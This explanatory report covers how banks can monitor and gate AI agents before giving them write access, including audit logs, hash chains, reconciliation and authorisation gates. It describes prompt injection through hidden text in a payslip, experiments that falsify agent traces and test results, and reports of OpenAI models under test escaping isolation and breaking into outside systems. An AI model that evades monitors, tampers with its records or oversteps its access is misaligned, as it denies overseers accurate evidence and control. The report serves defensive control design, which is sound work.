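# Monitoring AI agents before giving them write access in banks and other regulated firms

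## AI agents, write access and how banks control changes

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and carries them out with software tools. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that all major US banks now deploy agents, in areas including wealth management and payments. An agent with read-only access can look at a bank's data but not change it. An agent with write access can change something outside itself, such as a customer record, a payment or a system setting, or send a message outside the bank. Banks, supervisors and researchers disagree about what should be in place before a firm grants write access. One proposal is that logging and independent observers should already be working. These systems record or judge the agent's actions from a place the agent cannot alter.

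### The agent loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance and the model fills in some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the steps and tools as it works. A tester can check every path through a workflow before launch but can't do the same for an agent, because its path is only determined once it is handling a case.

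The model only produces text and, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then uses that result to generate its next request.

An invented example, used from here on, shows how the loop works. A bank's agent handles requests to change credit-card limits. A customer with a limit of $3,000 asks for $8,000. The bank's software gives the model her request and a list of available tools. The model calls a tool to get her file, and the software runs the query and returns her income, payment history and current limit. The model then calls a tool to get the lending policy, and the software fetches it. If the policy allows the increase, the model calls a tool to set her limit to $8,000, and the software makes the change in the card system.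 If the policy rules it out, the agent records a refusal and sends her a message.

Nothing at the bank changes until that last call. The loop looks the same at every turn, and the model emits a request whether it is reading or writing. The last call is a write because of the tool it calls and the permissions of the service account (a login for software rather than a person) that the tool runs under. The refusal is also a write, because it leaves a record and a message.

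Where a tool runs also affects whether the bank can record or stop an action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the customer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The tool that sets a credit limit would be a client tool, so the bank's own code would receive the agent's request before making the change. The bank can put a recorder or a gate (a checkpoint that allows, blocks or holds an action) at that point, which it can't do with a server tool.

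### Telling reads from writes

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. It lets a tool's author label the tool as read-only or destructive, and software is supposed to assume that an unlabelled tool may make destructive changes. These labels are only hints, and a careless or hostile author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol's maintainers advise developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual safety guarantees. A bank therefore has to enforce read-only access through the service account's permissions in the underlying system, rather than through a label or an instruction to the model.

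A database command can look read-only and still change data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that a command beginning with SELECT, the usual word for a query, may call a function that writes to the database.

Reading data becomes riskier once the agent can also write. Suppose the customer uploads a payslip with hidden text telling the agent to approve the maximum. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions planted in a document, so what the agent reads can corrupt what it writes next. An otherwise harmless message can also leak whatever the agent has just read. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard against such leaks. After a session has read data, the guard moves any call that could send information out to their most cautious class, unless the firm has approved every destination beforehand.

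### Which writes a bank can undo

Writes differ in how fully they can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo. A full copy of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a snapshot taken beforehand. Whoever made the change must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the other two, so a bank with perfect logs can still be unable to reverse what its agent did.

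Applied to the invented bank, with a wire transfer added for contrast, the conditions give these results:

| Write | Earlier state on record? | Can the agent restore it? | Outsiders affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent draft reply | Yes, if the software keeps versions | Yes | No |
| New credit limit | Yes, if the system keeps the old value | Only if the agent may also lower limits | Once the customer learns of it or spends |
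| Refusal message | Yes | No, it can only send a correction | Once the customer reads it |
| Wire transfer | Yes | No, the receiving side must return the money | Yes |

A change to a credit limit is harder to undo. For the first few minutes, the bank can restore the $3,000 limit without anyone noticing. But if the customer has already bought a $6,000 holiday, restoring the limit doesn't remove the debt. Reversing the agent's change can also undo later work by colleagues. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased legitimate edits that someone had made after the agent's. At the bank, a fraud analyst might cut the limit to zero an hour after the agent raised it, and automatically restoring the earlier value would reopen the card.

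*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agent actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that can be reversed, and those for which compensation is impossible or impractical. It traces this scheme to the "saga" in database research (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), in which each step of a long transaction comes with a compensating step. The paper treats the mix of these actions in a task as a structural property, known before execution begins. This would help a bank sort its tools in advance, but it simplifies a little, because whether a credit limit change can be cleanly reversed depends partly on what the customer does next.

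Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes by reversibility, from R0 for reads to R4 for disclosures and any tool the classifier doesn't recognise. Their registry covers 536 tools, with 333 at R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 at R4. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and they look unreliable. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. People may therefore disagree about how reversible a tool's actions are even if they agree that reversibility matters.

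### How much agents already act

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of "action" tools used by agents rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Their source is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study. Stein collected 177,436 tools from public MCP repositories and used a language model to sort them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels.

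The percentages are shares of downloads. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers (the packages that contain the tools) and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. An agent may never call a tool that a developer has installed, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are piloting. Packages for software development and other IT work made up 90% of the downloads. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools when each tool is counted once, regardless of downloads.

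The figure is decent evidence that developers increasingly want agents that act, but poor evidence of how often a bank's agent writes to a customer record, because a bank's internal tools never appear in a public repository. Two other results from the same study are more relevant to banks. Among tools from legally registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose from 21% to 71%. The number of public servers able to execute payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, although that count too measures what is available rather than how often it is used.

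### Controls built for staff and software

Banks have long had to stop dishonest clerks and faulty programs from changing records unnoticed. The Basel Committee's guidelines, *Operational risk* (2026), cover most of the controls banks use. National bank supervisors agree on common standards through the Committee.

Under separation of duties, one person prepares a change and another approves it. The Basel Committee describes dual control as a process using "two or more separate entities (usually persons)", so the entities could include software. But the control depends on the approver being able to notice what the preparer missed or hid. If one agent proposes the $8,000 limit and a second approves it, and both run on the same model and read the same policy text, the bank has two entities, but a single fault could affect both. Stein raises the same concern on a larger scale, that a fault in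 a widely used model spreads to every agent that runs on it.

In an access review, managers check who can do what and withdraw permissions that a job no longer requires. The Basel Committee wants defined processes for managing privileged users, and the FFIEC (2016) handbook for US bank examiners covers logical security, database security and log management. Access reviews assume a fixed job more than any other control does. A card services clerk does roughly the same work all year, so a reviewer can compare the clerk's permissions with their duties. An agent chooses its steps case by case, so a reviewer can tell from its permissions only what it could do, and can tell little even about that if the agent has a general-purpose tool such as a browser.

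Under change management, before a bank introduces a new process or technology, the business assesses the risks, the risk function challenges that assessment, and someone monitors the change during and after its introduction. This process relies on software behaving between releases as it did in testing. But an agent can behave differently because its provider has updated the underlying model or because a customer has phrased a request in an odd way.

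One Basel control is that bank employees should spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties, so that whoever takes over has a chance to find anything they were hiding. Agents don't take leave, but a bank could imitate the effect by sending an agent's cases to staff for two weeks and comparing the results.

Under the three lines of defence model, front-line staff and their managers own the risk, the risk and compliance functions oversee them, and internal audit gives independent assurance that the arrangement works (ORX, *The three lines of defence model explained*). In the example, the card business is responsible for every limit its agent sets, the risk function challenges the evidence that the agent is fit for the job, and audit tests the work of both. This model depends least on who or what does the work, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model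 Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists it among the controls that carry over to agents.

Banks' existing rules for statistical models are based on the premise that a model's output is an estimate, which, according to the same comparison, does not carry over to agents. A wrong credit score does no harm until somebody relies on it, whereas a wrong limit set by an agent is already in the card system. The comparison also includes a counterpart to a borrower's probability of default, which is the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps. If the steps are independent and each has a chance *h* of a harmful action, this is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, so a one-in-a-thousand chance per step becomes about 63% over a thousand steps. This is classed as only a partial transfer in the comparison, because the data on such failures are thin and keep shifting.

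Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on the subject, recommend treating agents as accountable actors, similar to human employees, each with its own identity and log. Reuters reported in November 2026 that some banks are moving in the same direction. The comparison with employees works well enough for credentials and limits, but it is weaker for controls that rely on a person having a career to lose.

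### Recording, detecting and blocking

"Monitoring" can mean recording, detecting or blocking. Recording keeps an account of what the agent did. Detecting means judging its actions, live or afterwards, and raising an alarm if something looks wrong. Blocking stops an action before it takes effect.

Suppose the agent sets a customer's limit to $80,000 by mistake. A recorder stores the old value, the new value, the time and the login. With only a recorder, the bank doesn't find the error until somebody looks. A detector compares the new limit with the customer's income and alerts an analyst four minutes later. A gate that blocks any limit above $10,000 prevents the change.

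Srikumar and Nguyen treat logging, real-time detection and human review of alerts as separate problems, because logging uses storage, detection uses computing power and review takes analysts' time. They also answer the objection that firms should constrain agents instead of monitoring them, arguing that constraints work only against failures someone has predicted and that monitoring is for the rest. The Basel Committee asks for prevention, detection and response in its guidelines. Response is easy to forget, but an alert about the $80,000 limit helps only if somebody can still freeze the card.

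### Three positions on what should come first

Some people want an independent record, made by a system that neither the agent nor its software controls, before the agent gets any write access. They argue that without this record, a bank cannot establish what happened and has no sound basis for trusting anything else about the agent. Others give priority to checking every action before it takes effect, because an accurate record of a wire transfer to the wrong account does not recover the money. A third group would expand permissions in stages. The agent might start in shadow mode, working on real cases while the bank records its outputs but does not act on them. It might then handle small limit increases, then larger ones, and lose permissions if its conduct worsens.

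A bank could do all three, and the dispute is mainly about which should come first and how much is enough. Much depends on how many of an agent's writes the bank can undo, and on whether a gate has enough information when the call is made to tell a bad limit increase from a good one. The staged approach works only if good conduct on $500 increases predicts good conduct on $50,000 ones. The case for recording first depends on whether investigators can work out from the records what the agent did, on what basis and with whose authority.

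## The case for an independent record before any write access

Suppose a bank gives its agent write access in January and installs an independent recorder in March. In April, a customer disputes a limit increase from February. Investigators can search the logs that the agent's own software kept, but if those logs omit who approved the increase or which version of the lending policy the agent had read, investigators can't add that information afterward. According to *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), later analysis cannot recover information that left no trace in any surviving record. Signing the old log in March wouldn't fix the problem, because a signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before the bank signed it.

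Losing the record of an agent's work matters more when the agent can write. If the agent only read data, the bank can run the case again and get roughly the same information. It can't rerun a limit increase that has already taken effect, so it makes sense to have the record in place before the agent's first write.

Other controls also need the record. A bank that widens an agent's permissions in stages has to count the agent's mistakes, and if the agent's own software supplies the count, the bank is relying on the system it wants to assess. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) calls for a tamper-evident log of every operation with side effects, partly to help people decide which tasks to delegate. It compares this log to a database's write-ahead log, in which the database records each change before making it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems,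 argues that without an independent log no other defence has a reliable record to check against.

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. After the researchers removed agent names from the output, the method still attributed 21% to 24% of it correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. That is a poor basis for settling a customer's complaint, and the bank would have had to plant the signal beforehand.

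### Who recommends this order

Deloitte UK's *Agentic AI in Banking* reports that some banks build agents first and try to add controls later, usually when the pressure to expand is highest. Deloitte recommends that a bank first define the whole process, including who is accountable and what evidence the process must produce. The bank then turns that design into technical requirements, such as permitted actions and audit logs, before deploying the agent. Deloitte claims that controls added late usually cost more and work less well, but it gives no figures for this, and it sells the design work it recommends.

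*Observability is the New Governance*, a roadmap from another consultancy, Synechron, follows a similar order. It has firms spend the first three months settling which decisions agents may make, what evidence to keep and how to capture activity across models, data and tools. At a June 2026 roundtable for financial firms held by Risk.net and the technology company Cisco, one participant called lack of visibility the biggest risk. The sponsored write-up, *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, urges firms to make agents' work observable before scaling it up, and notes that firms lack the tools to use much of the log data.

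All of these publishers or sponsors have something to sell. They also set looser deadlines than the first write, with Deloitte using deployment and the roundtable using scale. The researchers' arguments about evidence support the strict rule, that an agent gets no write access until an independent record is running, better than this advice does.

### Four places to observe from

A bank can record an agent's work in the agent's own trace, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the system the agent changes, or in the operating system and network underneath. These four options compare as follows for a change to a credit limit.

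| Observation point | What it captures | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trace | Prompts, stated reasoning, tool calls and results | Anything the agent's software drops; proof that the limit changed | The agent, if its tools can reach the file; the team that runs it |
| Tool gateway | The request, the authority behind it and the decision to allow or refuse | Reasoning; any action that takes another route | Gateway administrators |
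| Card system's change log | Old limit, new limit, time and login | The reason for the change; attempts that never reached the card system | Database administrators |
| Operating system or network | Programs started, files changed, connections made | What those events mean for a customer's account | Administrators of the machine or network |

The agent trace has the most detail. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs the full text that the agent's software assembles before each call to the model, along with every tool call, every use of the agent's memory and every file change. With a trace like this, an investigator could check whether that text included the lending policy when the model set the $8,000 limit. The paper also logs the model name the software requested and the one the provider reported, because a provider can change which model a name refers to. It keeps the logging component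 hidden from the agent.

Most agent traces have weaker protection than an ordinary operating system's audit trail. The kernel, the core program that controls the machine, writes that trail, so the programs under audit don't write their own records. *Ring-0 by Default* points out that an agent's own tools can modify the files that hold its transcript.

A trace can be incomplete even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and all of them looked complete. At a bank, a record could omit an agent's attempt to set a limit of $80,000 in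 the same way, and show investigators only a second, more modest attempt.

A gateway captures failed attempts as well as successful ones. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), every call that requires a credential must pass through a component that signs it. When the component allows or refuses a call, it records the agent, the person whose authority the agent is using, the action, the target and the outcome. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, don't pass through this component, so the design relies on reports from the agent's own software and labels them as such.

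The card system's change log is the record closest to the customer's data. If an agent bypasses the gateway, the log still records its write, provided the bank has switched on logging for every route into the database. The usual weakness is that the agent shares a service account with another program, such as an overnight batch program, so the log shows the same login for both. An agent with write access therefore needs an account that nothing else uses.

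Operating-system records work best for agents that run commands on a machine. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) intercepts commands for deleting, moving and downloading files, then adds the agent's own stream of events. It also takes snapshots of the file system before and after each run, which reveal a changed file regardless of the command used. Network records can expose agent behaviour that nobody thought to look for. American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue. Here's what banks can do about it* reports that a firewall at Alibaba flagged new agents trying to reach parts of the company's internal network.

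One observation point is rarely enough. Dai and colleagues built a program that changed a failed test result into a pass before either the model or the trace received it. The log of messages to and from the model therefore contained the same false result as the trace. The operating-system log had captured the test's real exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure), which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. For the invented bank, the best pair is probably the card system's change log, which proves what changed, and a gateway log, which records refused attempts and the authority behind each request. The trace is still useful for understanding the agent's reasons.

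### What the record has to contain

Nian and colleagues break an audit into five questions, each with its own dimension and two measures.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions on record; share of necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, on record; total amount missing |
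| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between breach and finding |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level on a four-step scale; time needed to verify |

Suppose the agent changes three credit limits in a day and its trace contains two of the changes, so action coverage is 2/3. If an auditor needs five fields for each change (customer, old limit, new limit, time and approver) and the trace includes four, record fidelity is 4/5, because fidelity is averaged over only the recorded changes. A log containing only "limit tool called" three times would have a coverage of 1 and a fidelity close to zero.

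Lifecycle coverage means recording the steps that led to the agent's final action. For example, the agent might request a $12,000 limit, be refused, then request $8,000 and be approved. If the record holds only the final, approved request, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was making a routine increase or testing for the highest limit it could get.

An agent's work counts as auditable under this scheme if the measures reach thresholds the firm sets. The researchers give no guidance on where to set them. None of the existing approaches they surveyed covered all five dimensions, and only two protected records against tampering.

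The result on policy checkability is the most useful for a bank deciding what to log. If a rule requires a set of fields *F* and any field in *F* is missing from every relevant entry, compliance is undecidable, however many entries there are. For example, a bank might require a person to approve any limit above $5,000 before it takes effect. To check this, an auditor needs the new limit, the approver, the time of approval and the time of the change. If the log omits the time of approval, the auditor can't tell from it whether the person approved the change before or after it was made.

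Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", and it is close to true by definition, but firms can easily get it wrong. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examined a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of a message. A bank that logged only these fields could record that its agent had set a credit limit but not the amount.

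The result applies to rules that software can check mechanically, not to questions such as whether a limit increase was in the customer's interest, which can't be answered from any list of fields.

### Hash chains, signatures and their limits

The integrity scale in *Auditable Agents* has four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their contents.
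- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries, so that a change to one breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: the recorder also signs entries, so that an outsider can check them without relying on the system that produced them.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different one. A recorder uses it to build a chain as follows:

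1. It hashes the first entry, "Customer A, $3,000 to $8,000", and stores the fingerprint *h*₁.
2. It joins *h*₁ to the second entry and hashes them together to get *h*₂, which now depends on both entries.
3. It does the same for each new entry, so that *h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁). The latest fingerprint, called the chain head, depends on the whole log.
4. An auditor later recomputes every fingerprint. If someone has changed $8,000 to $4,000 in the first entry, the result no longer matches the stored *h*₁.

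A person who controls the whole log can still change an entry undetected by recomputing every fingerprint after it, or delete the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The bank therefore has to regularly give a copy of the chain head, the latest fingerprint, to someone that person doesn't control. *Agent Authenticator* attaches the current head to each request it signs, so every service the agent uses holds a copy. It also sends out a signed heartbeat, so others can prove there is a gap if an administrator stops the recorder.

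To sign an entry, the recorder combines the entry's fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The entry's reliability still depends on who holds the secret key. If the agent's own software has it, the software can sign a false entry as easily as a true one.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to its software and made the software write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

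The four-level scale therefore ranks records by how well they resist later changes, not by who wrote them. A Level 3 log from the agent's software may be worse evidence than a Level 1 log from a card system that a separate team runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

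### Why an agent's own log can't rule out a missing write

Zhao asks how a firm could check a claim such as "a person approved every limit increase that the agent made on Tuesday". Before anyone looks at the evidence, the firm has to state which version of the policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records it will use and who writes them, and how it will reach a verdict from them. The verdict can be that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecidable.

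Suppose that on Tuesday the invented bank's systems hold these records:

| Limit increase | Agent trace | Card system's change log | Approval system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A, $3,000 to $8,000 | 10:02 | 10:02 | Approved 10:01 |
| Customer B, $2,000 to $6,000 | 11:15 | 11:15 | Approved 11:12 |
| Customer C, $4,000 to $9,000 | No entry | 11:16 | No entry |

An auditor who has only the trace can find two increases, but two different histories would produce that trace. In one, the agent made two increases, both with approval. In the other, it also made a third without approval, and its software failed to log it. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a sound method has to give the same answer in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the answer has to be "undecidable". Signatures don't change this, because the two logged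 entries have valid signatures in either history.

The auditor can settle the matter by comparing the trace with the card system's log in both directions. Checking each increase in the log against the trace shows that Customer C's is missing from the trace. The auditor would then check each increase in the trace against the log to find any that the agent reported but never made. Financial auditors use the same two tests, which they call completeness and occurrence.

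Reconciliation shows that a third increase happened, but not necessarily that the agent made it. In an example Zhao constructed for teaching, a mail gateway delivered four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contained only three. The agent might have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log might have lost the entry, or a person might have used the same account. Zhao treats the case as undecidable until another record identifies the sender. At the bank, a service account that only the agent can use would show whether the agent made the increase. If the approval system's log is also complete for that day, the missing approval contradicts the claim.

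Approvals need independent records too. In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's chat interface logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no record of the approval. Zhao treats this as a breach of the firm's policy, because the interface entry shows only that something happened on a screen under that user's account. So the bank should fill in the last column of the table from its approval system, not from the agent's record of who approved.

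A bank that wants to tell its board that an agent never acted without approval needs records covering every route by which the agent can write. To support that claim, an auditor must match every write to an approval, because a single unapproved write would disprove it. The card system's log, for example, won't show a payment that the agent made through another system.

Zhao's proofs assume that the independent systems record accurately, and he has not tested the method. Dai and colleagues provide some measurements, using a ledger kept outside the agent's software that logged its traffic with the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. They altered one item in each of 66 records and compared the records with the ledger mechanically, under rules they had fixed before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records as containing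 something false. On another 115 altered records, in five formats, it caught 109. In that test it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and 1 after they added more exemptions.

Careful reading of the agent's record was a poor substitute for an independent one. The three models that Dai and colleagues used as examiners correctly named what had gone wrong in a run 74% to 91% of the time. But two of them detected only 49% of the altered records, and the third, which detected 85%, also flagged 42% of the genuine records as altered. Groups of three human volunteers, deciding by majority, detected 37%. These were coding tasks of seven minutes at most, so the figures may not carry over to a bank's case files. Reviewers at a bank would probably face the same problem, though, because a well-made false entry looks like a true one to anyone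 without an independent record to check it against.

The ledger in these experiments was independent of the agent but not of the firm that ran it. A customer or supervisor who suspects the bank of rewriting its logs needs a copy held by someone else to check them against. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. A bank could make a similar arrangement with its provider, though the copies would contain customers' data.

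### What US banks were reported to be doing in November 2026

Reuters reported on 23 November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening control of their own agents. The banks were responding to a series of incidents in July, when OpenAI models under test got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that no bank had suffered such an incident. It relied on unnamed sources, and several details came from only one of them.

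Three sources said that banks were separating passwords, activity records and critical security controls more firmly from agents, so that an agent could not alter evidence of what it had done. The banks had tested or extended some barriers that already existed. One source said that institutions need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. Banks were also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials, which would defeat any reconciliation that relies on logins.

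Other measures limit the damage an agent can do. Banks were capping how long agents can run and how much work they can do. Four sources said banks were reviewing kill switches, which disconnect an agent from other systems, and ways to find any processes the agent had started. Because stopping an agent can halt its work, banks were testing backup arrangements for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

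Supervisors had already been asking about some of this. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June that they were emphasising human oversight and kill switches. The banks' readiness is harder to judge. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US bankers by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. The survey asked bankers where their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill switches while 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates this result, because a bank can have something in place even in the area where it is least prepared.

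The Reuters report is good evidence that banks now value records beyond an agent's reach. It is weaker evidence for starting those records before agents get write access, because these banks were already using agents in payments and other businesses when they began tightening controls. They seem to have been doing at least part of the retrofitting Deloitte warns about.

### Whether a record prevents anything

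The objection that a record prevents nothing is correct for wire transfers and other writes that a bank can't undo. For these, the bank needs a way to stop a bad action beforehand, such as a gate or a person's approval.

A record can still limit harm from writes that the bank can undo, if someone checks the record promptly. Suppose the agent misreads a new policy and gives 40 customers a day too high a limit. The bank will find the error after about 40 customers if it checks each day's changes against the policy overnight, but after about 1,200 if it waits for a monthly review. By then, many of those customers will have spent the money.

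Nian and colleagues reply to the objection that a blocked action still needs an explanation and an allowed one still needs a trace. But their own evidence weakens the case for recording first. Some of them built Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is trivial when a language model takes seconds to respond. If one component can check and record with so little delay, a bank has little reason to install the two functions separately. The record-first view then requires only that the record exist by the time of the first write and that part of it come from somewhere other than the gate, because a gate can't log a write that bypasses it.

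Detailed records also put privacy at risk, because they copy customers' data into another place that thieves can attack. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection law but don't resolve it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests keeping the minimum that an audit needs and giving each group of readers access only to what its role requires. This is sensible, but keeping the minimum conflicts with the lesson about undecidable rules, since a field that looks unnecessary today may be needed to settle a later dispute.

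### Testing the observer before granting write access

Zhao proposes testing whether auditors reach the right verdicts after someone plants known violations in a set of records, deletes some fields and entries, and re-signs a shortened log. A bank could adapt this test and should run it while the agent still has no write access to real accounts. The bank first lists every way the agent could change something and names the system that will independently record each one. It then connects those systems to a test copy of the card system, where staff carry out the actions below through the agent's service account. The people who compare the records shouldn't know which actions are planted.

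| Planted action | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| An approved increase to $8,000 | Matching entries from the gateway, card system and approval system |
| An increase made directly in the database, bypassing the gateway | The card system logs it and the comparison flags it |
| A request for $80,000 that the gateway refuses | The gateway keeps the attempt and the card system shows no change |
| Three tool calls in one reply | Every call is on record, including any that the software rejects |
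| A false line in the agent trace reporting an increase | The comparison finds no such change in the card system |
| A log with its last ten entries removed and a fresh signature | The chain head held outside the team doesn't match |
| An attempt to edit or delete the independent record with the agent's tools | The attempt fails and leaves an entry |
| The recorder switched off for five minutes | An alarm reaches a named person |

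The bank should mix these with ordinary cases to measure false alarms, because analysts will stop reading a comparison that flags one in ten genuine increases. For each rule that governs credit limits, it should also have someone decide, from the independent records alone, whether a sample of changes complied. If the records are not enough to decide for any rule, the bank should add the missing field and repeat the test.

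A handful of planted writes is not enough to test the observer. If it records all of *n* planted writes, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3/*n*. With 60 planted writes, that limit is roughly 5%, and with 300 it is 1%. The calculation assumes the planted writes resemble real ones, so the bank has to include unusual cases such as timeouts, retries and two changes to the same account within a second. If the observer misses even one write, it should fail the test until engineers have found the cause, because a logging fault tends to drop the same kind of write every time.

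The team that built the agent should not assess the test results. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues against using the word "verified" on its own, and calls for a statement of who did the checking, what evidence they used, how independent they were of the agent and when they stopped checking. The bank can include those details in the document that authorises write access. It should repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool or its software changes. It should also plant a few writes on dummy accounts in the live system, because logging settings there may differ from those in the test copy.

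The bank also has to decide what happens if the recorder fails after launch. In the safest setting, the card system accepts a change from the agent's account only after the recorder confirms storing the request, similar to a database's write-ahead log. While the recorder is down, the agent can still read files and draft decisions, but staff make the limit changes themselves.

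## The case for checking each action before it happens

If an agent sends a wire transfer to the wrong account, an independent record of the transfer can't reverse it. People who would prioritize checking actions before they happen point out that the bank's one chance to prevent this loss was just before the payment left.

The argument also covers changes that a bank can reverse. A clerk who raises a credit limit without permission has broken the rules even if the customer can easily afford it. Similarly, even if monitoring shows that an agent has behaved well a thousand times, the agent still needs permission to make the next change.

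### Authority outside the model

GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* makes this case to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies and had asked for comments on a report about AI. Malka Sprung, GOLDAi's founder, wrote the attached working paper, dated July 2026. The submission is one company's opinion, and the Board has not endorsed it. Sprung discloses that GOLDAi has a prototype of the design it recommends and a pending patent application.

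According to Sprung, testing, monitoring and human review "govern the probability of acceptable behavior, not the bank's authority to produce an effect". Adding a second AI to watch the first doesn't help, because the second also only judges behaviour. Sprung would separate the model's recommendation from the bank's determination, which decides whether an action may proceed under a stated version of the bank's rules. In the running example, the model could recommend a limit of $8,000. A separate system would then permit the change, permit it with conditions, deny it or refer it to a person. The model would never hold the credentials to change the limit itself.

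Participants in the June 2026 roundtable held by Risk.net and Cisco took a similar view. According to *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, they still wanted policy manuals and committee reviews, but noted that these don't control an agent at the moment it uses a tool, so some controls have to be built into the workflow. The write-up also warns that adding another approval layer to existing processes won't be enough. These points support using gates, but only as part of a wider set of controls.

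Neither source shows that gates reduce losses. Sprung reports that the prototype passes its own tests but makes no claim about how it compares with other designs. Sprung expects fewer unauthorised actions but more refusals and referrals where the rules don't cover a case, and lists this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Reference monitors and approved transactions

The idea of checking every action is older than language models. In 1972, James Anderson wrote a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer safely. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of what a program may do each time that program tries to use data. The monitor had to be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

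A language model can't meet these conditions. An instruction telling the agent never to set a limit above $10,000 fails the second condition because hidden text in a payslip may override it. It also fails the third because nobody can test a model completely. A short rule in the card system that rejects any higher figure could meet all three.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply the first condition to each tool call, arguing that a system should authorise every action separately rather than give the agent a broad credential at the start and trust it from then on. They also discuss an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a junior clerk who may not raise limits might ask the agent to raise one. If the gate checks only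 the agent's permissions, the clerk gets the increase, so the gate has to check the clerk's permissions too.

Anderson's study came from a military setting. In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records than about secrecy. Their model lets people change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. It also requires separation of duty, so whoever certifies a program can't run it. Each permission allows a particular user to run a particular program on particular data.

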